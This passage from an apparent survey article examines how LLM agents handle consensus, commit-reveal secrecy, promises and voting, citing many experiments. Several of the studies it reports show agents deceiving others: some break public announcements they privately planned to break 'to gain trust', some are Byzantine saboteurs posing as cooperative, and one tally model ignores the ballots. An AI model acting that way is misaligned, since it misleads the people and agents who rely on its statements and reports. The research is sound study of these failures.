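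The wording of the prompt affected the result even when every agent was honest. Berdoz and colleagues tested two versions. One warned that the network might contain Byzantine agents, meaning participants that may depart from the protocol in any way, including by lying. The other stated in capitals that there were no malicious agents and added "trust them!" Qwen3-14B reached valid consensus in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% with the reassurance, and took about twice as long with the warning. Berdoz and colleagues attribute these differences to the mere mention of adversaries, but both prompts mention them. A prompt with neither the warning nor the reassurance might produce results anywhere between the two.

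A program can solve the version without adversaries in a single exchange. Each participant sends its starting number to all the others, adopts the smallest of all the numbers, its own included, and stops. If four participants start with 31, 7, 44 and 19, all of them adopt 7. They must agree because everyone has the same numbers, and the result is valid because one of them started with it. The textbook-style *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) uses the same reasoning in a harder setting: once all participants have the same view of the inputs, they can use any consistent rule to choose one. In Berdoz and colleagues' harness, the method would take two of the 50 rounds, one to propose the starting numbers and one to propose the smallest and vote to stop.

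### Prompting a goal and prompting an algorithm

None of the consensus prompts contains a rule like "adopt the smallest number". In each round, the agent's instructions are to look at what most agents are proposing and choose "a value that helps reach consensus". The rest of the prompt covers the voting procedure, the conditions for winning and the answer format. When four agents draw from 51 numbers, they usually start with four different ones, so there is no majority to join. The agents then all have to come up with the same way of choosing a value.

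The 41.6% therefore measures how often small models can devise a protocol together, not how often they can follow one. With the prompt "reach agreement", the models have to devise the protocol themselves, whereas "adopt the smallest number you have received, then vote to stop" gives them one to follow. DPBench includes both kinds of prompt for the same model and task. Gemini deadlocked in 90% of runs when given only a goal and in none when given an algorithm.

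Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues (2025), in *LoopBench*, tried to separate inventing a method from carrying it out. They placed 3, 5 or 11 agents in a ring, and each agent had to choose one of two colours without matching either neighbour. In a ring with an odd number of agents, at least one neighbouring pair must share a colour, so a single matching pair is the best possible result. The agents could not send messages, but they saw their neighbours' past colours and kept private notes. If all the agents start with the same colour and switch at once, they can keep switching forever.

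OpenAI's reasoning model o3 escaped the loop, often after writing itself a note to wait a turn before switching, but weaker models, including o3-mini, did not. Parsaee and colleagues then copied the notes from a successful o3 run into the prompts of three o3-mini agents, and the group escaped in 2 of 3 trials. Three trials are too few to establish a rate, but the result, like DPBench's, suggests that a model may be able to follow a coordination rule it could not have devised.

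Newer models may need less help. In a small additional test, a GPT-5.1 agent proposed that when everyone has the same colour, the agent with the smallest number should switch and the others should stay. Like the parity rule, this uses the agents' numbers to make them behave differently. One LoopBench baseline, an ordinary program, works without such a rule by updating its colour with a fixed probability of 0.3 at each step. On every ring it stayed closer to the best possible result than o3 did, though it was also more likely to disturb a good arrangement once it had found one.

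AgentsNet, from July 2025, was an early large test of coordination under goal-only prompts, which describe the desired result but no method. Its agents can exchange messages only with their neighbours in a network, for a fixed number of rounds. The table shows the share of problems solved in networks of 4 to 16 agents for three of the five tasks.

| Model | Agree on 0 or 1 | Elect one leader | Choose a different group from every neighbour |
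|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 96% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 89% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67% | 38% | 21% |

The near-perfect scores on agreement are consistent with the Qwen groups' failures because the tasks differ. AgentsNet's agents choose between two values instead of 51 and have no starting values to abandon, and the harness decides when the discussion ends. Copies of one model that all tend to choose 1 would pass without communicating. That similarity makes it harder for neighbours to choose different groups, a task that even the best model failed in more than a third of cases.

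Grötschla and colleagues found that some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out. In other groups, agents followed strategies that they never mentioned to their neighbours. Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them. In one run, three agents had correctly worked out that all four were connected to one another. Then, in the last round, the fourth announced that the network was a star with itself at the centre. Two of the three changed their answers, and the group failed. A written algorithm would have removed the need to negotiate a strategy, but agents could still have acted on a false report.

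Larger networks were much harder. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 48% of the problems in the small networks but almost none with 100 agents. All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how well the models of late 2026 coordinate.

### What code could guarantee against adversaries

In their second experiment, Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. The Byzantine agents had instructions to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. They could propose any number but had to send the same message to everyone. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the rate of valid consensus, again mostly through timeouts.

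Here the coded alternative is less simple, because a consensus counts as valid only if an honest agent started with the chosen number, a requirement called strong consensus. *Distributed Consensus Revisited* (Neiger, 1993) showed that the number of honest participants this needs depends on how many values are possible. *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) states that the problem has no solution if N ≤ mt, where N is the number of participants, t is the maximum number that may be faulty, and m is the number of possible values. In this experiment m is 51, so a group with one adversary would need at least 52 agents and a group with four would need at least 205, but the actual groups had 9 to 12.

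For example, suppose nine agents propose nine different numbers, and one of them is an adversary that made up its number but otherwise behaves normally. The other agents can't distinguish it from an honest agent, so whichever number the group chooses might be the made-up one. The adversary doesn't need to send conflicting messages, so the experiment's ban on them doesn't make a guarantee possible. Since no program could have guaranteed valid consensus in these groups, it would be wrong to blame the models for every failure to achieve it.

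Code could guarantee something slightly weaker. In this harness every message reaches all agents unchanged, so they all have the same list of proposals, in which a missing proposal can count as 0. Each agent could sort the list, drop the t lowest and t highest numbers, adopt the smallest one left and stop. All honest agents would then hold the same number after one exchange, and as long as they outnumber the adversaries, that number would lie between the lowest and highest honest starting values. If the honest agents start between 12 and 40, a single adversary cannot move the result to 0 or 50. It might still get the group to adopt 25 when no honest agent started there, which strong consensus forbids.

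The problem is harder if an adversary can send different numbers to different agents, because the honest agents must first agree on a common list. *Byzantine Agreement with Median Validity* (Stolz and Wattenhofer) gives an algorithm that still keeps the result within the range of the honest agents' numbers. With t adversaries, it takes t + 1 phases and needs at least 3t + 1 participants. According to *General Convex Agreement with Near-Optimal Communication* (Dufay, Ghinea and Paramonov, 2026), the standard limits for agreement are that adversaries make up fewer than a third of the participants without digital signatures and fewer than half with them.

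Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, combined a prompt with a coded filter of this kind. Fifteen honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, had to agree on a number from 0 to 50. Any common number counted, even if no agent had started with it. The prompt included a vague instruction to move towards the bulk of the other proposals. In one batch of ten runs with two adversaries, the agents agreed once without the filter. When the harness removed the two lowest and two highest proposals before the agents saw the rest, they agreed in all ten runs.

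The filter also helped when there were no adversaries. Groups agreed in 6 of 10 runs without it and in all 10 when it removed the six lowest and six highest proposals. That leaves each agent with two or three middle values out of about fifteen. The model still makes the final choice, but the filter has already removed most of the disagreement. Anand and Pappas also made the adversarial test easier by instructing the adversaries to push towards the extremes, which are the values the filter removes. They acknowledge that a cleverer adversary could evade it by proposing numbers inside the honest range.

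## Keeping a choice secret and fixed: commit-reveal

Unlike the agents in the consensus experiments, bidders in a sealed-bid auction and voters in a secret ballot have a reason to hide their choices. A commit-reveal exchange protects such choices in two stages. Each party first publishes something that fixes its choice without revealing it. Once everyone has done so, the parties reveal their choices.

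### Hiding, binding and nonces

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on certifying AI models, writes a commitment as com = Commit(m; ρ), where m is the message, ρ is a random value and com is the string that the sender publishes. A commitment scheme needs two properties, hiding and binding. Hiding means that com leaks nothing about m, which protects the sender from the other parties. Binding means that nobody can feasibly open the same com as two different messages, which protects the other parties from a sender who tries to change the message later.

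The standard scheme uses a cryptographic hash function H, which turns any input into a short, fixed-length string that nobody can feasibly reverse. The sender publishes H(value, nonce), where the nonce is a single-use random number. Later the sender reveals both, and the others hash them and compare the result with the published string. The commitment field in Albayaydh and Zhao's auction schema is meant to hold such a string.

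To change its choice unnoticed, the sender would have to find a different pair with the same hash, which cryptographers call a collision. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking that remote computers run a model honestly, bases its binding guarantee on the assumption that nobody can find a collision. That assumption no longer holds for the older hash function SHA-1. *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends its successor, SHA-256, where security matters most.

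Without the nonce, the scheme is binding but not hiding. Suppose everyone knows that a bidder will bid $40, $65 or $90, and the bidder publishes H(90). A rival can compute H(40), H(65) and H(90) and see which matches. Allowing any whole-dollar bid up to a million would barely help, because an ordinary computer can hash a million numbers in about a second. With a random 128-bit nonce, the rival would have to try up to 3 × 2¹²⁸ inputs, or about 10³⁹.

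A bidder that regrets its bid can refuse to reveal it, so the protocol also needs a rule for unopened commitments, such as forfeiting a deposit. A rival can also copy another bidder's published commitment and, once that bidder reveals, disclose the same value and nonce. Including each bidder's name in the hashed text prevents this.

### What a model can do by itself

An agent in a commit-reveal exchange has seven things to do.

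| Step | Model alone | Reliable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a value | Can do it | No help needed |
| Draw a random nonce | Picks predictable numbers | Tool that reads the computer's secure random number generator |
| Hash the value and nonce | Very unlikely to get a new hash right | Hashing tool |
| Store both privately | Has nowhere to put them in an ordinary chat | Private memory in the harness |
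| Wait for the other commitments | May or may not follow the instruction | Harness that accepts no reveal before the last commitment |
| Reveal the value and nonce | Can do it if both are still in its context | Harness that supplies the stored pair |
| Verify the other reveals | Can compare strings but not recompute hashes | Hashing tool that returns "match" or "no match" |

Language models tend to favour particular numbers when asked for a random one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked a model 200 times for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. For numbers from 1 to 10 it answered 7 in 97% of calls, and its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. Models from five other families also favoured certain numbers, including 73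 and 47.

If the $90 bidder drew its nonce this way, a rival could hash each of the three possible bids with 42 and identify the bid about 78% of the time. Trying every nonce from 1 to 100 would always work and take at most 300 hashes. A long string can vary more than a number below 100, but a model that picks some numbers more often than others probably does the same with strings.

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that strong models produce fairly random numbers when they run code or work through the steps of a pseudo-random number generator in their reasoning. Such a generator computes its output from a starting number called the seed, so anyone who guesses the seed can reproduce the output. A model that makes up its own seed again favours some values over others. Models can also copy programmers' common habit of writing a fixed seed into their code. Even an even spread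 of numbers does not guarantee secrecy. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for reducing the bias but cautions that it is not cryptographically secure.

Hashing is harder still. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) includes a hashing task on the premise that a model may have memorised the hash of a common string such as "hello" but cannot compute a new one without a tool. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) splits MD5, another older hash function, into 196 tool calls that a model must make in order. The tools do most of the arithmetic, while the model carries four intermediate numbers from call to call.

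By the compounding formula, an even chance of getting all 196 calls right requires an error rate below about 1 in 280. A model without tools would also have to do the arithmetic, where a single mistake would almost certainly produce a wrong hash. An honest bidder's reveal would then fail the check, making the bidder look like a cheat.

An agent with these tools still has to be prompted to use them in the right order, keep the nonce out of its public messages and check what the others reveal. Checking may be the easiest step to neglect, and some of Schabert and Peters's agents did neglect it.

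### The Hangman experiment

An ordinary chat model cannot do the storage step. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. In a standard chat interface, the model sees only the visible conversation, and the interface discards any private reasoning after each reply. If the model chose a word in its reasoning, it no longer has that word when the player makes the first guess.

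Baldelli and colleagues prove that such a model cannot keep a choice both secret and fixed. Suppose the host has announced only that its word has six letters, and the player asks whether it contains an A. The host must say yes if the word is "planet" and no if it is "python". But the model draws its reply from a distribution π(reply | transcript, question), and the transcript and question are identical in both cases, so the same distribution cannot guarantee the right answer for both words. Writing the word into the conversation would keep the choice fixed, but the player could then read it.

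The proof requires that the secret could have been either word. A model that picked "planet" every time it read the opening message would answer consistently without any memory. Its secret would be fixed but not hidden, because anyone with access to the same model could replay the opening and find the word. Real models tend to favor one word. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret words, gpt-oss-120b most often gave "planet", gpt-oss-20b "python", Qwen3-32B "elephant" and Qwen3-235B "apple".

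To test whether a model has a fixed secret, the researchers had a scripted player make a few guesses, then copied the conversation several times. In one copy, the player asked the host to reveal the word. In each of the others, the player asked whether the secret was a particular word, and the host had to answer yes or no. The five candidates included the revealed word, and all of them fitted the letters known so far. A host with a fixed secret confirms the revealed word and rejects the other four.

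The table shows the share of Hangman games in which the host passed, out of 50 per cell.

| Memory | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Best of four retrieval systems | 6% | 14% | 6% | 8% |
| All past reasoning kept | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Private notes, updated when the model chooses | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
| Private notes, updated by the harness every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

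Without memory, gpt-oss-120b often confirmed several words as the secret, while gpt-oss-20b tended to deny every candidate, including the one it had revealed in another branch. The retrieval systems did not help because they store what the participants said, which did not include the secret.

Private notes repaired most of the damage and took up only about a tenth as much space as the full reasoning. But in these games, instructing the model to use its notes worked much less well than having code ensure that something was written. Qwen3-32B passed 12% of games when it could decide when to update its notes. It passed 92% when the harness made a separate model call to update them after every turn.

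Memory was less effective in a second task, in which the model played a patient with a hidden illness and answered questions about symptoms. With notes updated every turn, gpt-oss-120b passed 96% of the time, but Qwen3-235B passed 56% and Qwen3-32B only 18%. Baldelli and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B tended to name the illness in its public replies, which private memory cannot prevent.

Storing a secret also doesn't bind the host to it, because the host can replace its notes between turns and the player has no way to find out. Storage lets an honest agent stay consistent. If the agent also publishes a hash of the secret at the start, the others can catch it if it later changes the secret.

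Baldelli and colleagues also tried the game on three commercial chat interfaces in November 2025. ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all played as if they had a stored word until asked directly, when they admitted they had none. A summary of Gemini's reasoning showed it choosing "GALAXY" and then, one turn later, answering that there was no A because the word was "JUNGLE".

Gemini then offered to restart the game and publish a hash of the word. As described, this would have failed. Gemini would have had to compute the hash correctly, and it had nowhere to keep the word until the reveal. It also didn't mention a nonce, so the player could have hashed every six-letter word in a dictionary and found the match.

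No published experiment appears to test a cryptographic commit-reveal exchange that relies on prompts alone. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) comes closest, with a design in which language models evaluate one another without knowing whose work they are judging. An agent submits a hash to a blockchain and reveals its identity after the network has confirmed the hash. A program on the blockchain then checks that the identity matches the hash, so the design gives no evidence on whether a model would carry out the exchange correctly from a written description alone.

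### Promises in plain words

Agents can also announce their choices in ordinary language and be expected to keep to them. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't itself change the sender's payoff and nothing obliges the sender to act on it. Such an announcement reveals the choice, which stays fixed only if the agent keeps its word.

The Diner's Dilemma shows why an agent might switch its choice. Five diners agree to split the bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5 to the person who eats it, while an expensive dish costs $8 and is worth $10. If all five order the cheap dish, each gains $3. If one switches to the expensive dish, everyone's share of the bill rises to $3.20, so that diner gains $6.80 and the others gain only $1.80 each. If everyone switches, each gains $2.

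*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games of this kind, each with three to five players. Each prompt gave the model every player's public announcement, including its own, and asked for its actual choice. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

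The prompt told the model to maximise its payout and did not ask it to keep its word, so the model had reason to break a promise whenever doing so raised its payout. Breaking a promise carried no penalty, and there was no later round in which others could retaliate. The researchers had also written the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not chosen to make.

This makes the 56.6% hard to interpret, because it depends on which announcements the researchers assigned. In the Diner's Dilemma, the model had to announce the cheap dish in half the scenarios and the expensive one in the other half. GPT-5's results match those of a player that always orders the expensive dish, and so breaks its promise half the time. In another game, where players contribute up to five tokens to a shared pool, a player always earns the most by keeping them all. GPT-5 departed from its announcement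 in 83% of those scenarios. A player that never contributes would do the same, because one announcement in six was zero.

GPT-5 therefore seems to have played these two games as if there had been no announcement. Other models may also have overlooked their announcements. A judge model rated the written explanations for 20,428 broken promises, and for most models the majority showed little or no recognition that a promise was at stake. The models did deviate less often when it harmed the group. They took a profitable deviation in 72.9% of the scenarios where one left the group no worse off, but in only 38.4% of those where one harmed it.

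The follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the agents make their own announcements. Five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent privately wrote a plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. The table shows how often the action differed from the announcement when all five agents ran on the same model.

| Game | Temptation | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
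|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Order expensive, share the cost | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | Go out while most others stay home | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch more fish than the lake can bear | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Leave an unpaid task to someone else | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public Goods | Keep tokens, share the pool | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | Save effort that the group needs | 15% | 0% | 25% |

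No model was consistently honest or dishonest. In the conditions where agents broke their announcements most often, they had already planned more than 90% of the deviations in private. For example, an agent would plan to order the expensive dish, announce the cheap one "to gain trust" and then order the expensive one. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, however, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's deviations were in its private plan.

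The prompt may have encouraged the planned deviations. It had separate questions for what the agent intended to do and what it would say in public, which suggests that the two could differ. The agent then saw its private plan again just before making its final choice. A written plan also does not prove what drove the model's behaviour, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

Whether agents kept to their announcements did not reliably show whether they cooperated. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents mostly announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which earned them nearly the full $3 each. Claude's agents broke every announcement in the first round of that game and only 6% in the second, but they earned about $2 throughout because they kept ordering the expensive dish and had only started announcing it truthfully.

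In mixed groups, the differences between models became costly. One Llama agent dining with four Claude agents earned an average of $0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned $2.62. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats an announcement as a commitment that others will honour, while GPT and Claude treat it as cheap talk.

The payoff gap is large, but this explanation is uncertain. In the all-Llama groups, each agent heard the others announce the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one anyway, so Llama may favour the cheap dish whatever the others announce. The gap also reversed in groups of two Llama agents and three GPT agents, where the Llama agents earned more. Still, a designer who combines models from different companies cannot assume that they all interpret "I will do X" the same way.

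Neither study tested a plain instruction that every agent must do what it announced, which is the condition that matters most for a prompt-only protocol. *When Agents Lie* leaves that test to future work. Both studies show what happens when a prompt rewards deviation and contains no rule against it, so they do not show how reliably agents would follow such a rule.

### Buffered messages and checked commitments

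The agents in *When Agents Lie* announced their choices one after another, so the later ones had read the earlier announcements. A harness can remove this advantage by buffering, which means holding back all messages until every agent has written one. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) did this for pairs of agents. Its software called the two models in turn, withheld the first message until the second agent had written its own, and then showed both messages before either agent acted.

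Buffering provides hiding and binding without cryptography. Nobody can read a message while it is in the buffer, and its author cannot change it after submitting it. The models don't need nonces, hashes or private memory. As with the coded auction, however, everyone has to trust whoever runs the software. Cryptographic commitments exist for situations without such a trusted party. Many groups of agents run on a single company's servers, where the participants already depend on the operator, so buffering is the simpler choice there.

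Buffering binds an agent to a move only if the message is the move itself, such as a bid. In Lorè and colleagues' games, the messages were only statements about a later move, and agents were free to do something else. The messages still had an effect. Across four small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. These figures measure how often agents repeated their previous move, so they don't show whether agents kept their word. A designer who wants simultaneous and binding choices should have the harness collect the moves themselves rather than announcements of them.

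Some promises concern work that an agent can only do later, so the harness can't collect the move in advance. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) turns such promises into records that software can check. In one example, two agents in Minecraft have to produce a crafting table, and neither has all the information about who should do what. One agent proposes, in a short formal language, that it will deliver planks and that its partner will then build the table. The software applies fixed rules to check that the two parts fit together and, if they do, records a commitment. It then carries out the steps in the game and inspects the agents' inventories to confirm the delivery. The partner owes the table only once it has received the planks.

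Small trained models completed as many tasks with this method as with free-form conversation, and their median time to reach a commitment fell by 68.2%. The agents shared a goal and gained nothing by cheating, so the experiment did not test whether agents keep promises when they have a reason to break them. It also did not involve hiding a choice. Zhu and colleagues record commitment fulfillment and task completion separately, because two agents can do everything they agreed to and still fail the task if they agreed on the wrong work.

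## Voting

In a vote, each participant casts a ballot that the rules allow, without relying on ballots it should not have seen. Someone then counts the ballots, breaks any tie and announces a result, which the losers have to accept. A prompt can describe all of these steps, but in experiments with voting agents, researchers have usually let the models perform only the first, casting ballots. Those experiments are therefore evidence of how well prompts alone work for casting ballots, but not for the later steps.

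### Who casts and who counts

*An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) had ten copies of a model rank the answers to multiple-choice questions. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) had 180 model voters choose among 24 city projects for Zurich. The master's thesis *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) had groups of three Llama 3 agents discuss a question and then vote on their final answers. It appeared online in July 2026 but dates from December 2024. In the benchmark *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026), one model votes alongside four simulated voters.

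| Step | Zhao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Kaesberg | Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cast a ballot | Model | Model | Model | Model, for one voter in five |
| Keep it independent | Each voter sees only the question | Each voter sees only the projects | Agents discuss first | Prompt lists the other ballots |
| Tally | Code | Code | Code | Code |
| Break ties | Not described | Not described | Code orders another round | Code applies a fixed order |
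| Accept the result | Not tested | Not tested | Partly tested | Not tested |

Code counted the votes in all four designs, so none of them tests a prompt-only tally.

### Valid ballots

Zhao and colleagues accepted an election only if all ten ballots were complete rankings in the requested format. On 5,700 four-option questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, GPT-4 produced acceptable elections for 98% of questions and Llama 3 8B for 34%. If ballots fail independently, the compounding formula puts Llama's rate of valid ballots at about 90%, since 0.9¹⁰ is roughly 0.35. With ten options to rank, Llama's rate of acceptable elections fell to 19%, while GPT-4's was 99%. That version of GPT-4 dates from January 2024, so format errors should be rare in late-2026 models. A harness can also reject a malformed ballot and ask for another.

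An AI voter can submit a readable ballot that breaks the rules. When Yang and colleagues gave each voter ten points to distribute, GPT-4 Turbo kept to ten, but LLaMA-2 often assigned more. The researchers' code rescaled the ballots to equal weight, so the extra points brought no advantage. A model that counted the votes by adding up the points would have given voters who exceeded the limit extra influence.

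The instructions can also cause errors. Kaesberg's prompt for ranked voting lists Solutions 1 to 3 but gives "0 2 1" as an example ballot. An agent that copies the example by counting from 0 might write 2 when it means Solution 3, and its ballot would look normal but support a solution it didn't intend.

Ballot layout also influenced the outcome in Yang and colleagues' study. They compared the overall project rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Reversing the list of projects changed LLaMA-2's ranking so much that τ was −0.2. GPT-4 Turbo's ranking changed less when the list was reversed, but reversing the projects' ID numbers raised some of its least popular projects. Neither model simply favoured the top of the list. Changing the type of ballot, for example from approving projects to ranking them, also affected the models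 more than human voters. Average agreement between ballot types was 0.81 for humans, 0.71 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.45 for LLaMA-2.

Both models date from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to how strongly list order affects current models. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) notes that the same voter profile can still produce different votes in different runs, so it takes the majority of an odd number of runs for each voter. That reduces random variation but not a consistent preference for certain positions or numbers. A harness could reduce the effect of such a preference by showing each voter the options in a different random order.

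### Independent votes

Independence matters most when a group votes to find a correct answer. If nine voters are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If all nine always make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than one voter. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that agents' errors are often correlated because the agents share training data and influence one another. Buffering the ballots prevents that influence, but copies of one model will still tend to make the same mistakes.

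Kaesberg's results suggest that reducing agents' influence on one another helps. On StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, mean accuracy was 58.3% when one agent proposed an answer and the others responded. It rose to 62.8% when every agent first drafted its own answer, and to 65.7% when they also saw one another's answers only between rounds. The last average leaves out the consensus methods, which need a speaking order, so the comparison is not exact.

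Open voting also allows agents to form blocs. In a leader-election game in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents carried labels such as Gpt and Qwen and could see how the others had voted. In one transcript, an agent switched its vote to another "fellow Gpt agent" to present a united front. A harness can remove the opportunity to do this by withholding the votes and labels, while a prompt asking for independent judgement would have to overcome the agents' tendency to side with those who share their label.

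### Nine ballots, two winners

Suppose nine agents vote on options A, B and C. If four rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A, the winner depends on the voting rule.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality: count first choices | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
| Instant-runoff: eliminate the last-placed option and pass its ballots to their next choice | 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Out | B |
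| Borda: 2 points for first place, 1 for second, 0 for third | 8 | 12 | 7 | B |

Suppose the prompt prescribes instant-runoff, and the model that counts the votes announces that A has won with four first choices to B's three and C's two. The counts are correct and add up to nine, so nothing in the announcement shows that the wrong option has won. Only someone who has the ballots and recounts them under the prescribed rule will notice the error.

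Kaesberg's ranked vote adds up each option's positions, so the lowest total wins. In this example, the totals are 19 for A, 15 for B and 20 for C. A model could also add the positions correctly but then choose the highest total, as it would with Borda points, and declare C the winner.

The rule can also change by accident when agents report through intermediaries. Suppose nine agents vote on a proposal in three groups of three. Two groups support it 2–1 and the third opposes it 3–0, so it loses by 4 votes to 5. If each group reports only its majority decision, the proposal wins 2–1. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two arrangements and notes that a group can forward its count and leave the decision to the top level. A prompt that tells each group leader to "report your group's decision" results in a vote among groups instead,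 perhaps without the designer noticing.

### When a model reads the ballots

Many agent systems let one model decide after it receives input from the others. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 52 systems and found that 23 left the final decision to one agent or a small group, while 13 used plurality, majority or consensus. They also tested a single deciding agent, which read the ten ballots and gave its own ranking. In a control condition, it read random ballots instead. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions answered correctly.

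| Model | One voter's ballot, picked at random | Plurality, counted by code | Model reads real ballots | Model reads random ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.6 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 70.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 64.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.3 | 73.9 | 70.1 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.0 | 45.9 | 36.5 | 32.2 |

None of these models beat a simple count by code, and Llama 3 8B did worse than a single randomly chosen voter. The last column, where the votes were random, is a better test of tallying. With four options, the winner of such a vote is correct about 25% of the time, so a model that faithfully reported the winner would score about 25%. GPT-4 scored 70.9%, which means it mostly disregarded the ballots and answered the question itself.

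That was useful here, and it broke no instruction, because the model's task was to form its own decision. In an election it would be a serious violation. A model prompted to "decide in light of the votes" may therefore give its own opinion when the designer wanted a count. Some designers do want the model's opinion. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes methods that prompt a model to compare candidate answers, because counting fails when only a minority has the correct one.

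A direct test of tallying would give a model ballots and a rule, ask only for the winner and compare its answer with a program's. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a related skill, reasoning about structured preferences. It concludes that models do this less reliably than commonly assumed, particularly when they must combine the preferences of several agents or when information is missing. The leader-election transcripts contain informal tallies. In one, an agent lists two supporters of a candidate and adds that there may be others in past messages, which an official count would have to settle. A few lines of code can count any of these ballots correctly, so a designer has little reason to give the job to a model.

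### Ties and votes without a result

An odd number of voters prevents ties between two options but not among three, where nine votes can split 4–4–1. A protocol therefore needs a tie-breaking rule. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), eleven models label texts and a Python library counts their votes. Ties go to the label that comes first alphabetically. This rule is arbitrary, but only 0.44% of the votes were tied.

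After a tie, Kaesberg's agents discussed the question for another round and voted again, up to a limit of five rounds. With one vote per agent, Llama 3 8B settled 99% of MMLU questions on the first vote. With approval voting, in which an agent may support any number of answers, 59% of its discussions ran to the limit, as did 89% of those with the larger Llama 3 70B. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, attributes this to the agents' agreeableness, because they often approved every answer. Such ballots are valid and the code counted them correctly, so this is a failure of liveness.

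Agreeableness may not be the whole explanation. The agents voted on numbered solutions, one from each agent, and the thesis does not mention merging identical ones. If all three agents give the same answer, approving all three is reasonable and produces a tie. This would help explain why approval voting hit the limit less often on hard mathematics problems, where answers probably differed more. It did so 16% of the time with the small model and 51% with the large one. But ties between identical answers should not lower accuracy, so they would not explain why the 70B model's accuracy on MMLU was 50.2% with approval voting, compared with 75.5% with one vote each. Some of the loss may come from the fallback after the last round, which the thesis describes as the first agent's solution in one place and the last agent's in another.

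### Ballots cast to change the outcome

A correct count does not guarantee that voters report their real preferences. In the nine-voter election under plurality, the two agents that prefer C end up with A, their last choice. If both rank B first instead, B wins 5–4, and they prefer B to A. If only one switches, A and B tie at four votes each, and whether that agent gains depends on the tie-breaking rule.

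The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any deterministic voting rule can be manipulated in some election if at least three options can win and no single voter dictates the result. Unlike a second-price auction, such a rule therefore cannot be strategy-proof.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure whether models misreport their preferences to get a better result. It contains 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates. Misreporting could benefit the model in half of them. The voting rules are plurality, Borda, approval, instant-runoff and Copeland, which scores candidates by their head-to-head results. The prompt gives the model its true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. Software tries every possible ballot, at most 120 per election, to find any that would improve the model's result.

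The prompt has four versions. One tells the model to vote truthfully, one tells it to get the best winner it can, one reminds it that honest voting matters, and one casts it as an expert in voting theory.

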